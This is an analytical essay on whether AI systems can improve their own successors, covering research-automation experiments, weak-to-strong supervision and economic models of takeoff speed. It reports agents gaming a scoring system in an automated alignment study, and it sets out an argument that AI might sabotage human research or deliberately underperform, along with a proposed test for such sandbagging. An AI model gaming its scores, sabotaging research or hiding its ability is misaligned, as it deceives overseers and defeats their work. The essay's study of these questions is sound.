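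Chalmers also recognised that intelligence might have an upper limit, and that a more intelligent system might not be a better designer. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers gives the thesis only brief support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's essay *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but Thorstad thinks it has grown much more slowly.

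This comparison shows that intelligence can require a lot of hardware. It is weaker evidence against the thesis itself, which relates intelligence to design ability, not to transistor counts. A deeper problem is that intelligence has no agreed unit. The same series of models might show constant gains on one scale and shrinking gains on another, so anyone who claims that gains are proportionate should first say what they are measuring.

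### How a model can surpass its builder

A builder doesn't have to understand an ability before giving it to a machine, because building a model doesn't mean writing out everything it can do. The people who write a chess program can lose to it every time, and a training program is far shorter than the billions of numbers it produces. The rest of what goes into the model comes from three sources.

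Training data supplies knowledge that the builder lacks. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people can correctly answer more questions about law and chemistry than any of its developers, who have read only a tiny part of that text.

Computing power turns the data into abilities through an enormous number of small adjustments to the weights. The builder chooses the rule for these adjustments but doesn't need to know what any particular weight should be.

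Search finds improvements that the builder couldn't have predicted, because the builder only has to recognise them from their results. If one proposed change in fifty helps and the test is reliable, 500 trials will find about ten useful changes.

Yampolskiy considered the field's fundamental open problem to be whether a system can intentionally invent another that is more capable, and so more complex. Training avoids part of this problem, because the builder can aim for greater ability without designing the mechanisms that produce it. The builder still needs a way to tell whether the new model is better, which gets harder once the new model can answer questions that the builder can't check.

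Data and chips can also make the builder look more important than it is. Suppose an AI trains a stronger successor, and a much weaker AI with the same data and chips trains one that is just as strong. Then f(A) is greater than A for both, but it hardly depends on A. Making the builder stronger would barely improve the successor, so the process wouldn't speed up. A swap test between two builders of different ability would show whether this is happening.

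### Testing the parts of the job

Building a successor involves several kinds of work, and an AI may be good at one and poor at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI notes that a failure in any part of the process can hold up all of it. Four abilities are worth testing separately:

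| Ability | How to test it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Give the AI a plan and have it write, run and debug the experiments | People have to get it past errors |
| Choosing questions | Give it a broad question and a budget, and have experts judge what it pursues | It settles early on a narrow or weak version of the question |
| Judging results | Mix sound studies with flawed ones and ask which to trust | It accepts both kinds at about the same rate |
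| Running large training | Record what it would do during a real run and compare this with what the human team did | Its choices work for small models but not at full scale |

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the first three. The researchers wanted a test that required the AI to do more than raise a known score. Submitting AI-written papers to a conference would do this, but peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

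Their alternative was a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The researchers did this with two NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model has shifted from its training data. In each case, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional credit for chips and full internet access.

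The agents did the engineering, and they also reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since nine of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

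The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas, but the agents gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left but spent them arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

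The results on judgement are harder to interpret. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they could have started again with a better experiment. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

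This might mean that AI can already recognise bad research but can't fix it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Including some good papers would have shown whether the AI could tell good research from bad.

To check whether the scaffold or the model was the problem, the researchers gave the data-shift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The model used a real dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it again made no new contribution. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

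Two papers and a handful of runs are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These weaknesses matter, but the papers had such basic flaws that a more sympathetic grader would probably have rejected them too. It is less certain that newer models would fail in the same way. For example, the researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

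Building a successor may not require open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on it and how much consists of raising well-defined scores, which agents are much better at.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

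The announcement is compatible with the two rejected papers. When a task is well defined, someone has already decided what to investigate, and often how to tell whether the work succeeded. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Over the preceding six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure counts brief corrections and changes of plan alike, so it doesn't show how much of the work the agents could have done alone.

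By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents wrote more code and monitored more training runs than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. OpenAI cautions that these usage measures are easy to collect but hard to relate to progress, and that available computing power grew over the same period.

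Less public evidence exists on whether an AI can manage a large training run. Kirgis and colleagues mention that in July OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to post-train a smaller model and saving researchers several weeks. In that case a stronger system improved a weaker one, which doesn't show that the model could manage the training of its own successor. A full-scale run costs too much to repeat after a bad decision, and a method that works in small experiments may fail at full scale. An AI that is excellent at running experiments could therefore still be a poor choice to manage a full-scale run.

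The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Clark can see internal results that outsiders can't, but his company's value depends on rapid progress, and his forecast is a personal judgement. For it to come true, an AI would have to choose the questions, judge the results and run the training as well as do the engineering. A laboratory in which people only chose the questions could move very fast and still not meet that standard.

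### Supervising a stronger model

Suppose an AI can do all of this work. At some point in training, the new model will become more capable than the AI grading its answers. If the new model simply learns to reproduce those grades, it will learn their mistakes too.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI. They were interested in how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. The experiment had three steps:

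1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new questions. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a much stronger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the stronger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure of success is again the share of a gap that training closes, but here the gap is between the weak model's score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 72 when trained on the weak model's labels and 84 when trained on correct answers, the share is 12/24, or 0.5. A strong model that only copied the weak model's answers would also score 60, so the share would be 0.

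On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a far weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, supervised it. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions. They had much less success teaching a model to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, and no method worked well on every kind of task.

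Their explanation is that the strong model already knows most of what it needs from its earlier training. The weak labels show it which task to perform, and it then does so better than its supervisor can. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) supports this with a theoretical result that the strong model's gain over its supervisor roughly equals how much the two disagree after training. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct answers, so a supervisor could in principle estimate the gain on questions it can't answer. But this estimate depends on the theory's assumptions, since a strong model could also disagree because it had learned something false.

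Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of human writing, including correct answers to tasks like those in the experiment, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A future model may also be very good at imitating its supervisor's mistakes, because it will be good at predicting how that supervisor thinks.

By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to look for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a 4-billion-parameter model that was learning to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between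 the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the results carried over to other tasks:

| Method | Share recovered in mathematics | Share recovered in coding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
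| Agents' second best | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

The agents had unlimited access to the scoring system for the chat task, so these transfers are better evidence than the 97%. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. Wen and colleagues write that they hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

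A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems produced an improvement of half a point, within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and list its recovered share as 0.78, below another method's 0.93. It is therefore unclear whether the best method would have worked. In a follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery, and the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

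These agents succeeded where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed, probably because they had a score to guide them. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. That seems plausible when agents can use a score to identify the good ideas afterwards, but running more experiments would not have helped the two agents whose papers had no such score.

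In this experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was improving the way one weak Qwen model trains another, and it was far more capable than either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Claude could supervise a successor more capable than itself, although a method that kept working at larger scales would make that easier.

### Why an AI might refuse

The tests so far ask whether an AI is able to build a stronger successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, asks whether it would be willing to. He is a law professor, and his argument turns a familiar worry about AI around:

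1. People have reason to fear an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals, because it may take their resources or prevent them from interfering.
2. An AI with goals of its own would have the same reason to fear a more capable AI.
3. Making sure that a more capable AI shares your goals is very hard, for an AI as well as for people.
4. So an AI that understood the danger would not build a stronger successor until it had solved this problem.

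Salib says that words like "fear" can be metaphorical here. The AI only has to act as if it were pursuing goals.

Salib defends the third step against the objection that an AI might be able to copy its own goal into its successor. He gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips. If its goal is to make as many clips as it can itself, a successor with the same goal will compete with it for metal. Even if both get credit for every clip, training might have taught the first AI to value bending metal, since that is how it earned its rewards. The successor might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. It would then make more clips but do less of the bending that the first AI values.

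Experimental evidence suggests that training can instil the wrong goal. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were always scarce in training, and the AI learned to collect every one. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Whether an AI would hold back from building a stronger successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, because most people can follow the argument about it, but very few can improve on the best AI and nobody knows how to give a successor the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the AIs have any say.

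The worrying alternative is an AI that learns early how to give its successors its own goals and then improves without limit. Salib argues that this would be likely only if giving an AI chosen goals were easier than improving AI, in which case people should soon be able to do it too.

He also considers an arms race, in which each AI builds a successor because it expects the others to. AIs might avoid this more easily than people do, since there may be only a few of them at first, and they might be able to read one another's code. They might also sabotage human research to prevent a stronger AI from appearing.

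Salib's argument is weakest when applied to current systems. He excludes AI that works as a tool and has no model of its own goals. A model that writes training code on request may be close to such a tool, and the company decides whether to build the successor. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain the danger of self-improvement, including the danger to AIs. More capable models now help with AI research every day, so being able to explain the risk evidently doesn't make a model refuse. These models may lack lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

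An AI with such goals might still go ahead. If it expected people to replace it soon anyway, refusing would not save it, and it might prefer a successor whose goals it had influenced. It might also accept some risk of losing control in exchange for a much better chance of getting what it wants, as many human developers do. Salib's argument gives a reason for hesitation, but its strength depends on the AI's goals and alternatives.

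An AI that is unwilling to build a stronger successor might deliberately do poor work, which would look like a lack of ability. To check for this, evaluators could give it two equally difficult tasks, describing one as work on its successor and the other as work on an unrelated small model. A consistent difference in quality would suggest that willingness is part of the explanation.

An AI has much less reason to refuse to improve a weaker model. In Salib's argument, the danger comes from the more capable system, whereas a small model with different goals could not easily take resources from its builder or resist correction. The builder can also check most of the small model's work. The builder would be less safe if people ran millions of copies of the small model, or if further training brought it close to the builder's level.

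## Tracing whether the gain returns to the improver

An AI that improves a weaker model is no more capable afterwards, so there is no reason to expect a larger gain when it starts on another small model. Working on the same model again usually yields less, because the AI has already made the easiest improvements.

The gains compound only if some of them reach the improver, or the system that replaces it. That can happen in three ways:

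1. A method that works on the small model also works on the largest one, so the next improver is better or takes less time to train.
2. The improved model is cheap enough to do research work in large numbers, and that research produces a better improver.
3. The improvement saves computing power or brings in revenue, which pays for more research.

Each of these routes has several steps, and any step may pass on only part of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop as a chain whose strength is the product of the strengths of its steps. Suppose that making training 10% more efficient produces a model that is 5% better at research tasks, and that this model raises the laboratory's research output by 1%. The first step passes on half of the gain and the second passes on a fifth of that, so a tenth of the original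 gain comes back. Because the strengths are multiplied, a single step that passes on nothing reduces the return to zero.

### Methods that carry over to larger models

Autoresearch is a good test of the first route because its results are public and its target is tiny. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, released it in March 2026. A person writes the instructions, and a coding agent such as Claude or Codex does the rest. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes the cycle:

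1. The agent edits the one file that contains the small model's design and training code.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in the training data.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The model it was improving had 12 layers and was about the size of OpenAI's first GPT.

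Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records how quickly his small-model project can match GPT-2, shows that training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because the new version's average test score over five runs was higher than the best of seven runs of the old version. Five days later, the agent had cut the time to 1.65 hours, 18% below what Karpathy had reached without it, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* Among other changes, the agent had chosen better starting values and widened the span of text the model attends to. Karpathy said that none of the changes was particularly novel, but he had missed them.

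None of this improved the agent itself. As Kahn points out, it was adjusting the training of a much smaller and less sophisticated model, not its own. Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that laboratories have used for years to tune networks automatically. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He may be right, but a stronger tuning method isn't recursive unless it also improves the agent doing the tuning.

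Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use agents this way, with swarms tuning small models and the best ideas being tried on larger and larger ones. The gain returns to the agents only if those ideas still work on a model as large as the one behind them. In Karpathy's project, one setting didn't carry over even between small models. He had tuned the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights, on a 12-layer model. A 26-layer model trained better with a batch twice as large, and the correction helped cut its training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76.

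Other methods have carried over much further. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible. METR (2026) classified the contest's 77 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. The third record introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting the weights, which the developers of two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted. People invented Muon, but four of the later records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate, though it adds that recent human records look much the same.

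### How gains depend on scale

An earlier estimate held that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They varied one component at a time in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much computation each version needed.

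Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and they overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

Most of the progress came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. Both changes are worth more as the amount of computation grows. At the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved by a total factor of 3,360, and that these two changes together account for a factor of about 1,300. That is 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%.

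The minor improvements kept roughly the same value at every model size that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so an 11% saving found by tuning a small model might carry over to a much larger one. But all the minor improvements together came to less than a factor of ten, and a search on small models may miss the important ones. A change like the transformer can look modest in a small experiment, and an agent that tests each idea for only five minutes could easily discard it.

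The evidence has the same weakness as the methods it describes, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test changes to the training data, though in Karpathy's project a new dataset cut training time by 27%, more than the agent's changes did.

A laboratory can test a method at several model sizes before it pays for a full run. A method that saves 10% at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters is a good candidate for the largest model, but one whose savings fall from 10% to 6% to 2% probably isn't. The laboratory then has to confirm that the next improver was trained with the method, because otherwise the gain doesn't return to the improver.

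### A case where the gain did return

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. The models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This made a heavily used piece of code, called a kernel, 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The models that benefited include the ones AlphaEvolve runs on, so the gain returned to the improver.

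The two percentages also imply that little was left to gain from this kernel. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, the kernel now takes about 19% less time. For that to shorten the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the run, so even an infinitely fast version would save about 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. AI speeds up the parts of training that are easy to measure, progress jumps, and then the parts it can't yet improve take up most of the remaining time. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity can at most double in speed.

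A 1% saving on a three-month training run brings the next model forward by about a day. The loop would accelerate only if that day, or the computing power saved, helped the next version of AlphaEvolve find a bigger saving. A swap test, which runs AlphaEvolve with the earlier and later Gemini models, would show whether it had become better at finding savings. Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as language models do. That is plausible, but most of the improvement would come from everything else that goes into a new Gemini.

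Saving people's time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Those experts can work on something else, which may contribute to the next model without being counted in the 1%.

### Cheaper models as research labour

A stronger AI can also benefit from improving a weaker one and then putting it to work. Suppose a laboratory uses distillation to make a small model that costs a quarter as much to run as its best model, and gives the small model the research tasks that the best one used to do. The same budget now buys four times as many hours of work.

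Output won't rise fourfold, because agents duplicate one another's work, try the best ideas first and wait for the same chips. As an invented example, let research output vary with the square root of labour:

output = √labour

Twice the labour then gives 1.41 times the output, and four times the labour gives twice the output. This assumes an hour of the small model's work is worth as much as an hour of the large one's. If it is worth half as much, the laboratory has only doubled its effective labour and output rises by 41%, and if it is worth a quarter as much, output does not rise.

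People also do some of the work. If agents and people each supply half of the labour, doubling the agents' contribution raises total labour by 50% but output by only 22%.

Chips may limit the gain further, since both agents and experiments need them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. If more agents only lengthen the queue of experiments, the extra labour adds little. How far labour can replace experiments is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

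To check this route, a laboratory could give some research teams the improved model and others the old one for a few weeks, with the same number of chips for each team. It could then compare how many of each group's findings hold up in larger experiments. Hours of agent work and lines of code are poor substitutes for this count, because labour can double while research output rises much less.

### Saved computing power and new revenue

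AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind says the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. That is a small share of a very large total, and its effect on AI research depends on who gets the recovered resources.

If a company has a million chips and uses 50,000 of them for AI research, recovering 0.7% of its total computing power frees the equivalent of 7,000 chips. Research computing power rises by 14% if all of that goes to research, and by 0.7% if every department gets its usual share. If the chips go to serving customers, research gains nothing directly. Comparing how the company allocates chips before and after the saving would show where the gain went.

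Revenue can return a much larger gain, but more slowly. A better product brings in money for chips and data, which make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual AI companies, even if AI has not yet had much effect on the whole economy. For a company that sells small models, revenue may be the main way that improving a weaker AI helps build a stronger one.

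In the short run, though, success with customers can slow research. According to Hindustan Times, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, warns that consumer use may have this effect because data centres have to divide limited capacity between paying customers, training and research. A model that is cheaper to run frees chips if demand stays the same, but a lower price may attract so many customers that serving them takes more chips than before.

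Revenue is also weak evidence of self-improvement, because a company can buy the same chips with money from a product that people improved. Only revenue that depends on the AI's contribution counts as part of the self-improvement loop. A company could estimate that share by asking how good the product would have been without the AI's work, and when it would have been released.

### How long each round takes

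A gain counts as returning to the improver only once the next improver is in use. Autoresearch completed 700 experiments in two days, but none of them produced a better agent. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Post-training takes much less time. New chip designs take many months to reach data centres in quantity, and new chip factories take years to build. These delays make the revenue route the slowest of the three when the money has to buy chips that don't exist yet.

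Training and testing also limit how much faster research can help. Suppose that a laboratory spends two months on research, three on training and one on testing, with no overlap, and that AI then makes the research ten times faster:

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| Training | 3 months | 3 months |
| Testing | 1 month | 1 month |
| Whole round | 6 months | 4.2 months |
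| Rounds a year | 2 | 2.9 |

A tenfold increase in research speed gives only 43% more rounds a year. If each round makes the improver 10% better, a year's improvement rises from 21% to about 31%. The laboratory could instead use the extra speed to do ten times as much research in the same two months, so that each round produces a larger improvement but takes just as long.

Laboratories can shorten these delays. They can post-train an existing model several times between full training runs and change its scaffold in an afternoon. A more efficient training method can also shorten a full run, so that halving the computation cuts three months to six weeks. So far, though, laboratories have mostly used such savings to train larger models. According to Hindustan Times, each new generation still takes more computing power to train than the last.

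Outsiders may also misjudge when a round ends, because a laboratory can use a model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic has done. The relevant date is when researchers start using the new model to help develop the next one.

### Signs of a loop wrongly called closed

Several features of a claim suggest that the gain has not returned, or that nobody has checked:

- The same model does the work in every round. Rising scores then show that the target had room to improve, and say little about the improver.
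- The evidence comes only from models much smaller than the improver. METR adds that training a small model from scratch is just one part of AI research, so even a method that works at full size may speed up the whole process very little.
- The record includes only successes. METR doesn't know how many failed attempts preceded the four speedrun records that credit an AI agent, how much computing power the agents used, or how closely people directed them. A gain that cost more than it saved is not a return.
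- The AI may have found the idea in its training data. In the speedrun, ideas taken directly from existing papers and software account for a speed-up of 6.7 times, against 1.6 times for ideas invented there. An agent that applies published ideas can be very useful, but its gains will slow once it has used the good ones.
- The improved model goes to customers, and the researchers keep using the old one. Any return then has to come through revenue, with the delays that involves.
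- The claim measures progress from an old baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with size. Compared with ordinary transformers, it is twice as high every year and doesn't grow at all. A laboratory could report rapid algorithmic progress of this kind in a year when neither its people nor its AI had found anything new.

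## Estimating takeoff speed from the type of loop

When an improvement also makes the improver a better researcher, the next round starts with more research ability but fewer easy improvements left to find. Progress speeds up only if the added ability outweighs the growing difficulty. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of this balance for technological growth in general, and several recent estimates of AI takeoff build on it.

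### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour, from people and AI together. Then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

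If the gains don't return to the improver, L stays fixed while A rises, so growth slows. If they return in full, a laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

In these invented cases, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

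| Case | β | r | Growth rate after each doubling | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains don't return | 0.5 | 1.2 | × 0.71 | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| Gains return | 0.5 | 1.2 | × 1.07 | 9 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| Gains return, but ideas get harder faster | 0.75 | 0.8 | × 0.90 | 18 months | 31 months | 17 years |

Each multiplier is 2^(λ − β) when gains return (2^0.1 = 1.07 and 2^−0.15 = 0.90) and 2^−β when they don't (2^−0.5 = 0.71).

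Even the accelerating case takes more than seven years to complete ten doublings, because it starts slowly and speeds up by only 7% with each doubling. The starting pace therefore matters as much as r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson, argues that the starting pace would be high. They expect that soon after AI could do all AI research, laboratories would be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

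Suppose that full automation multiplied research labour by 100. With λ at 0.6, growth would be about 16 times as fast (100^0.6), unless a shortage of chips slowed it. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would then take about six months with r at 1.2 and about thirteen months with r at 0.8. So a fast takeoff is possible even with r below 1. Progress would slow from its initial pace, but a laboratory could make large gains before the slowdown became noticeable.

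In practice, only part of an efficiency gain may feed back into the loop. If L rises in proportion to A^s, where s is the combined strength of the steps that feed the gain back, growth accelerates when r × s is above 1. If r is 1.2 and s is 0.5, the product is 0.6, so each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 13%.

### What the evidence says about r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

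Eth and Davidson applied this reasoning to several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. Forethought's article on three types of intelligence explosion reports that Epoch AI's estimates of r for such areas range from 0.8 to 3.5. It also cites a later estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden, who adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency and estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

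If λ is 0.6 and gains return in full, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate almost in half at the low end of that range and raises it by about 35% at the high end. Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that software alone could sustain acceleration.

Part of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that differ by method and by how much of development they cover. "Pretraining" here means the first large training run. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply the following values of r:

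| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, frontier-sized models | 2.5x | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3x | 1.0 |
| All of development, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| All of development, higher estimate | 10x | 2.1 |

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year, but these numbers include people who do no research. If effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be 1.6.

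Estimates that count only researchers also leave out the chips they use. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so part of the historical progress probably came from running more experiments. A study that attributes all of that progress to researchers will overestimate what extra AI labour could achieve on a fixed number of chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill attribute the continuing disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

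### Whether extra labour can replace chips

Eth and Davidson treat the shortage of chips for experiments as one of two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how serious it is. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a laboratory can replace computing power with labour, and it determines the condition for acceleration:

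- If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing chips, for example through more careful design and choice of experiments. The condition is still that r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the contribution counts. If chips account for a third of it, an r of 1.2 has the effect of 0.8.
- If σ is below 1, the number of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as efficiency rose. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

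They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more computing power per employee. The size of this response implied σ = 2.58, so chips and labour looked like good substitutes.

But experiments on leading models need more computing power as the models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced each company's raw computing power with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could afford. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

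The second estimate depends heavily on an assumption about research computing. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run, one of the quantities they needed to observe, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has somewhat better data but omits the size of the leading models. If that size didn't matter, adding it should have left the estimate unchanged.

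Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could get around the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same capability, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second version. There, a better algorithm improves the experiments and the leading model by the same proportion, so a laboratory with enough chips for five full-sized experiments still has enough for only five.

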